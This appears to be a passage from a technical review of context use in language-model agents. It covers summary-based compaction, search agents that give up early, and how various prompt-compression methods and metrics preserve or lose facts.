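Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement with Belcak and colleagues. When an agent repairs software, its work is stored in files, so it can reopen a file if the summary leaves something out. In Mittal's tasks, an account balance exists only in the context. Once the model carries forward a wrong balance and the old turns are gone, it can't recover the right one. Belcak and colleagues accept that compaction has this limit. In their example, an agent tosses coins and later has to report the result of a particular toss, but a summary of fixed size can't hold an unlimited number of results.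 Their remedy is to save the whole conversation to a file that the agent can search.

The models also differ, and a stronger one should write better summaries, but model strength isn't the whole explanation. In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a 32,000-token limit and simple tasks with inputs up to 24 times that long. When it relied on summaries, it lost or invented details in two tasks, one that required remembering certain sentences word for word and one that required keeping a Sudoku board up to date. The first task involved no reasoning, but summaries preserve exact wording poorly regardless of which model writes them.

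The method of shortening matters too. Shao and colleagues let the model edit its context like a file, so that it could delete an irrelevant search result and leave the sentence next to it untouched. In one run, a model coordinating several others made 163 such edits and kept its context at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, editing was 11.4% more accurate than the best existing method on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, and took 21.5% less computation. The difference in accuracy was smaller after training. When Shao and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3.5-9B to edit its context, it answered 42.5% of those questions correctly, only 0.4 points more than with summaries after the same training, though the reduction in computation was larger, at 38.8%. Losing context does less harm on search questions, because an agent that loses a page can find it again.

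Mittal compared whole and shortened histories only on the three tracking tasks. In a fourth task, the models used a tool to follow a hidden chain one link at a time. Even with the whole history, DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell from 100% on chains of four links to 27% on chains of 16, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 100% to 7%. These prompts were presumably far shorter than the models' windows. Both models are old, but their results suggest that an agent can fail at a long task even when its context is short.

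### Giving up before the window is full

Search agents can also fail because they stop searching long before they fill their windows. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models with windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens on questions that require many web searches. They sorted the runs by whether the agent answered with confidence, gave a wrong answer while admitting doubt, said it couldn't find the answer, or reached a limit without answering. On the BrowseComp questions, GLM-4.7 said it couldn't find the answer or gave a wrong answer while admitting doubt in 58.2% of its runs, and it never reached a limit.

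The longer a run was, the more likely the agent was to give up. Difficult questions lead to both long searches and failure, so context doesn't explain all of this pattern. But agents also gave up on questions that they answered correctly in most of their other attempts. Among runs of similar length, those with more failed steps were generally more likely to end with the agent giving up. Telling the agents to keep searching made almost no difference, lowering GLM-4.7's rate of giving up only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

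Changing what was in the context made a large difference. These are GLM-4.7's results when it wrote a summary and cleared its history every time the context reached 32,000 tokens:

| How the run ended | Full history | Summary at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 33.8% | 49.0% |
| Gave up, or doubtful wrong answer | 58.2% | 1.4% |
| Confident wrong answer | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| No answer | 0% | 41.6% |

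Replacing the old turns with a summary changed what the agents did next, so the record of failed searches had probably been influencing their decision to stop. The agents were using that part of their context, in the first section's strongest sense of the word, and it made them do worse. Even with the summaries, however, they didn't solve most of the questions they had given up on. Most of those runs continued until they reached the 100-turn limit that Xia and colleagues had set.

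The agents also made 62.8 tool calls per question instead of 27.7, so part of the improvement may come from the extra searching rather than the shorter context. The exact limit had little effect on accuracy. Qwen3.5-397B answered 46.6% of the BrowseComp questions correctly with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 45.0% with 64,000, a difference well within the variation between runs, though it gave up far more often with the higher limit. The best method depended on the model. Handing parts of the search to separate copies of the model, which report back only their conclusions, worked best for Qwen but was the worst of the seven methods for GLM-4.7, though still better than keeping everything.

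To test the role of extra searching, Xia and colleagues ran an agent with its full history several times, discarded the runs where it ended up unsure or gave up, and took a majority vote among the rest. With the same number of tool calls, the best method of shortening the context still beat voting on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, where agents often gave up. On a third set of questions, where they gave up less often, voting did as well or better.

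## How much of the original text can a model still use after compression?

The summary that an agent carries into a new conversation is one form of prompt compression. Other forms shorten documents or instructions before the model reads them, usually to save time and money. Compression also lets researchers test context use directly, because they have the original text. They can check which facts the shorter version keeps, give both versions to the same model, and compare its outputs.

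Hard compression shortens the text, usually by deleting words, and people can still read the result. LLMLingua, for example, uses a small language model to find the most predictable tokens and deletes them. "The secret code of the river is 4821" might become "secret code river 4821". The code should be among the last tokens deleted, since nothing before it makes it predictable. Soft compression replaces the text with a few learned vectors, which are lists of numbers that enter the model where tokens normally would but don't correspond to any words. People can find out what a learned vector contains only by testing what a model can do with it.

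Compression ratios usually count tokens, which makes soft compression look more drastic than it is. A token from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 can carry at most 17 bits. A vector of several thousand numbers can hold far more, so replacing 500 tokens with one vector does not necessarily lose 99.8% of the information.

### Four ways to measure what survives

KL divergence measures how far compression changes the model's predictions. Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022), in *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, trained a set of vectors θ for each prompt to minimise:

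average of D(p(text | full prompt) ‖ q(text | θ))

The text consisted of sentences from a large, varied collection. In all four sizes of GPT-2 they tested, the divergence fell as they allowed more vectors. This measure doesn't require reference answers, but like the other averages over tokens discussed earlier, it can hide the loss of a particular fact.

Reconstruction tests measure how well a model can reproduce the original text. Wingate and colleagues added "Now repeat the text:" after the compressed vectors and measured the probability of each original token. They scaled the results from 0, the probability without any context, to 1, the probability with the full prompt. This accounts for the many words that grammar alone makes predictable. For one paragraph, 64 vectors preserved details such as the names Frank and Cindy and their work as bakers. With a single vector, only a few words,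 such as "Frank" and "France", remained clearly more probable than without any context.

Question answering tests whether the model can use particular facts. As Wingate and colleagues reduced the number of vectors, answers about a passage's recurring themes held up better than answers about details it mentioned once. In *500xCompressor*, Li, Su and Collier (2024) compressed text further, replacing up to 480 tokens with 16, four or one. Their test abstracts were newer than the model's training data, so it couldn't have memorised them. They report that the model retained 62–73% of the capability it had with the full text. That percentage isn't adjusted for questions the model could have answered without any text. On two sets of questions, scores rose when they cut the compressed tokens from four to one, which suggests that those answers depended little on the text's details.

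The fourth measure, grounding, is the extent to which the original text supports the model's response. In one method, a language model splits the response into separate claims and checks each against the original, ten sentences at a time. This can detect invented details. But it measures corroboration, as defined in the first section, so a claim from stored knowledge counts as grounded if the original happens to support it.

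### Combining the measures

Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, combined task performance, grounding and information preservation in one framework. They tested LLMLingua with a budget of 350 tokens and xRAG, which turns a whole context into one vector. xRAG starts with the kind of vector that a search system uses to compare documents, and a small trained network converts it into a form the language model accepts. Mistral-7B wrote all the answers:

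| Task | Full text | No text | LLMLingua | xRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ten paragraphs | 0.664 | 0.276 | 0.306 | 0.297 |
| HotpotQA, relevant paragraphs only | 0.772 | 0.276 | 0.696 | 0.374 |
| TriviaQA, general-knowledge questions | 0.773 | 0.590 | 0.727 | 0.691 |
| QuAC, conversations about an article | 0.869 | 0.834 | 0.846 | 0.838 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.477 | 0.440 | 0.305 | 0.336 |
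| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.834 | – | 0.805 | 0.803 |

The scores for QuAC and the summaries are BERTScores, which use a model's representations of words to compare meanings. The other scores are the share of answers that were exactly correct.

On the ten-paragraph questions, xRAG kept 45% of the full-text score, but the no-text column shows that the model could get most of that without any text. The share of the text's benefit that xRAG kept is (0.297 − 0.276) / (0.664 − 0.276), or about 5%. On QuAC, removing the text lowered the full-text score by only 4%, and both compression methods lowered it by at most 4%. By the same calculation, xRAG kept about a tenth of the text's benefit on QuAC and LLMLingua kept about a third.

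LLMLingua's 0.696 is less impressive because it shortened those prompts only from 341 words to 312 on average. On GSM8K, the researchers compressed worked examples, and with either method the model did worse than with no examples, perhaps because the form of the compressed examples was unfamiliar to it.

Grounding fell much more than the summary scores did, from 0.97 for summaries written with the full papers to 0.62 with LLMLingua and 0.39 with xRAG. To test how much information xRAG's vectors preserve, Łajewska and colleagues asked the model to restate passages from them. When the passages came from outside xRAG's training data, only 28% of the names, dates, numbers and other entities reappeared in the restatements. Places survived most often (39%) and dates least often (22%). One restatement changed the year of a composer's wedding from 1983 to 1985 and added that the composer was also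 a lyricist.

Different requests produced very different restatements, so Łajewska and colleagues advise against relying on just one. If a fact is missing from a restatement, the vector may not contain it, or that request may have failed to bring it out.

### The right topic but the wrong number

Suppose a 100-word description of the river includes its code, and compression changes only the code, to 4827. The word-overlap score is 0.99 because 99 of the 100 words match. A one-sentence summary of the description might not change at all, since it probably wouldn't mention the code. But a model asked for the code will now give the wrong answer.

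If the model gives 4827 a probability of 0.90 and spreads the rest evenly over the other codes, the correct code has a probability of about 0.00001. Its log-likelihood is 11.4 nats lower than with the original text. Deleting the river sentence would have lowered it by only 9.1 nats, so the wrong digit reduces the log-likelihood more than leaving the fact out.

Errors like this occur in real compression. When Łajewska and colleagues retrained xRAG to preserve more detail, one restatement gave a town's population as 1,870 instead of 1,871. BERTScore detects such errors poorly. In *CLaRa* (2025), it stayed near 0.90 at every compression ratio, while the share of entities preserved fell as compression increased.

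*When Less is More* (2026) contains a stricter test of the same problem. The researchers trained compressors of different sizes to turn text into vectors, which a separate model then decoded. Some questions concerned facts that the researchers had deliberately changed, such as Einstein being born in France. Others depended on exact relations, such as who hit whom. These are the results for three Qwen3 compressors at a ratio of four to one:

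| Compressor size (parameters) | BLEU | BERTScore | Changed facts | Exact relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 4 billion | 0.94 | 0.996 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 32 billion | 0.97 | 0.998 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The largest compressor reproduced the wording best but did worst on the questions. According to the paper, this is because larger models more often replace unusual facts with what they already know, and paraphrase where they should copy. With a BLEU score of 0.97, few words can be wrong, so the errors may fall mostly on the details the questions ask about. Alternatively, the decoder may be better at copying from the vectors than at answering questions from them. The researchers also trained every size with the same procedure, which may not have suited the largest.

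Questions about exact details need plausible wrong options. *Telegraph English* (2026) uses near misses, such as 4.3% where the original text has 4.8%, so a model can't choose correctly just by knowing the topic.

### Reconstruction is not the same as use

When Łajewska and colleagues retrained xRAG, it reconstructed passages better but didn't always use them better. They trained it first on single sentences and then on passages with one vector per sentence. The share of entities that appeared in the model's restatements rose from 13% to 50%. But on the ten-paragraph HotpotQA questions, it scored 0.145, about half its score with no text. With only the relevant paragraphs, it scored 0.462, compared with 0.375 for the original design, which used one vector for everything. The model could restate short passages from the new vectors, but apparently couldn't find and combine the right facts among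 many vectors.

Training for reconstruction may also use up space that a task needs for other information. *Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors* (2025) argues that a compressor trained to reproduce everything has to store tokens that no later question will need. It also reports that the training updates for reconstruction and for predicting further text soon pointed in almost unrelated directions. The paper treats this as evidence of interference, but limited space is a more convincing explanation, because a small step in an unrelated direction should leave the other objective almost unchanged.

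The opposite can happen too, where a model uses vectors from which another model can barely reconstruct the text. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Structural Bottleneck*, define a reconstruction loss for each layer of a compressor. They take the compressed vectors from layer ℓ, give them to the answering model with a request to reproduce the passage, and compute:

L_ℓ = total loss on the original tokens / number of original tokens

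Across the methods they compared, a lower reconstruction loss went with better answers. Their layer-by-layer results are for question answering, with a separate compressor trained on each layer of the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B:

| Layer used for compression | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Input representations | 44.5 |
| Layer 5 | 61.4 |
| Layer 9 | 63.9 |
| Layer 14 | 60.7 |
| Last layer | 49.4 |
| All layers combined | 66.6 |

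Many methods take their vectors only from the last layer, which did worse than every earlier layer except the input. Ye and colleagues think details become diluted as later layers prepare to predict the next token. This fits the finding, described earlier, that usable information about the context levels off or falls in the last layers.

They then trained a new, small decoder to reconstruct texts from the finished vectors of three methods. Its loss was 0.64 nats per token for their own method and 4.29 for an older one, ICAE (perplexities of 1.9 and 73). Yet the model that ICAE's vectors were made for scored an F1 of 65.9 when answering from them, compared with 73.4 for a model tuned to answer from the full text. Some of those answers may have come from knowledge stored in the model, but it seems likely that the model could also extract information from the vectors that the new decoder couldn't.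 As with usable information, how much can be recovered depends on which model uses the vectors.

Ye and colleagues also convert the losses to a scale on which 0 is a uniform guess over the vocabulary and 1 is perfect reconstruction. ICAE scores 0.635, which sounds like nearly two-thirds of the text. But a decoder can beat a uniform guess without any vectors, just by predicting each word from the ones before it. Without that baseline, the 0.635 doesn't show how much the vectors contributed. (The figure for 500xCompressor, 0.645, has a further problem, because the new decoder received only last-layer states, while the method normally passes on information from every layer.)

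### Right answers from damaged text

A model can answer correctly after compression has destroyed the evidence, because it learned the answer in training or can infer it from the question. Li and colleagues point out that their model wrote "Kato modules" when reconstructing an abstract about "Kato complexes", but correctly wrote "complexes" when answering a question. The question contained the phrase "What type of complexes", so the word was already in the prompt.

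*KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by checking the compressed text itself. For each of 4,102 cases, it lists the facts that a reader would need, and GPT-5.2 judges whether the compressed text still supports each one. The cases include names that could refer to two different people or things, facts that hold only under a stated condition, and minority views that appear in a single sentence. A case counts as a success only if the compressed text still supports every necessary fact.

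The originals averaged only 3,100 tokens, but the best model, Gemma-4-31B, kept every fact in just 66.8% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 61.6%, and each of the four dedicated compressors did so in less than 10%. Keeping every fact is a demanding standard, because if each of four facts independently had a 90% chance of being kept, all four would be kept only 66% of the time. In 61% of the cases where all four Gemma models failed, the largest had lost only one fact.

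Raising the length limit to four times as many sentences also increased Gemma-4-31B's success rate on the ambiguous names from 33.3% to 71.4%. These rates are somewhat uncertain because the automatic judge agreed with people on 93% of individual facts. If its errors were independent, it would get at least one fact wrong in about a quarter of cases with four facts.

Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, propose a similar check for conversations. They measure:

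critical atom recall = critical commitments still recoverable / all critical commitments

A commitment is anything that could make a later response wrong if it were lost, such as a decision or a restriction. In one example, a fluent summary of a conversation about a trip to Lisbon keeps the user's budget and interest in bookstores but leaves out that the user doesn't want a rental car. Someone has to list the critical commitments first. So far, only a small diagnostic study supports the proposal.

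A model may fail to use a fact that survives compression. *TPBench* (2026) checks separately whether compressed dialogues still contain the current value of a detail and whether a model then answers with it. In one set of dialogues, a method called uniform stride kept the value in 40.2% of cases, and the model answered 66.4% of those correctly. LLMLingua-2, a later version of LLMLingua, kept it in only 18.2%, but the model answered 82.7% of those correctly. These two accuracy rates can't be used to judge which method's output is easier to read, because each method kept the value in a different set of dialogues. Even with the full dialogue, the model gave the right value only 69.1% of the time, so some of the errors after compression may have other causes.

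### Longer answers from shorter prompts

Compression can also change how much a model writes. Johnson (2026), in *Compression Method Matters*, cut programming prompts to their first 30% of words. In the MBPP benchmark, the task description comes in the middle of the prompt, so a request for a function that adds two numbers became "Write a Python function to solve". DeepSeek's answers grew to 56 times their original length. In the HumanEval benchmark, the function's name and inputs come first and usually remained after the cut, and DeepSeek's answers grew only fivefold.

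Johnson's method is much cruder than LLMLingua, so the 56-fold increase is mainly evidence of how one model responds when its prompt doesn't make the task clear. GPT-4o-mini's answers changed much less. The direction of the effect is uncertain for HumanEval, because DeepSeek's answers there shrank from 123 tokens to 68 in Johnson's pilot study.

Milder compression can shorten answers. In a randomized trial on a working system, *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (2026) found that cutting prompts to half their length shortened output to 0.72 times its usual length and lowered costs by 28%. Cutting prompts to a fifth of their length left output slightly longer, at 1.03 times its usual length. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) found that compressing prompts raised the total cost, by up to about 15% on average across five benchmarks, because the models wrote more. If output tokens cost three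 times as much as input tokens, an answer that grows by 167 tokens cancels the savings from cutting 500 tokens from the prompt.
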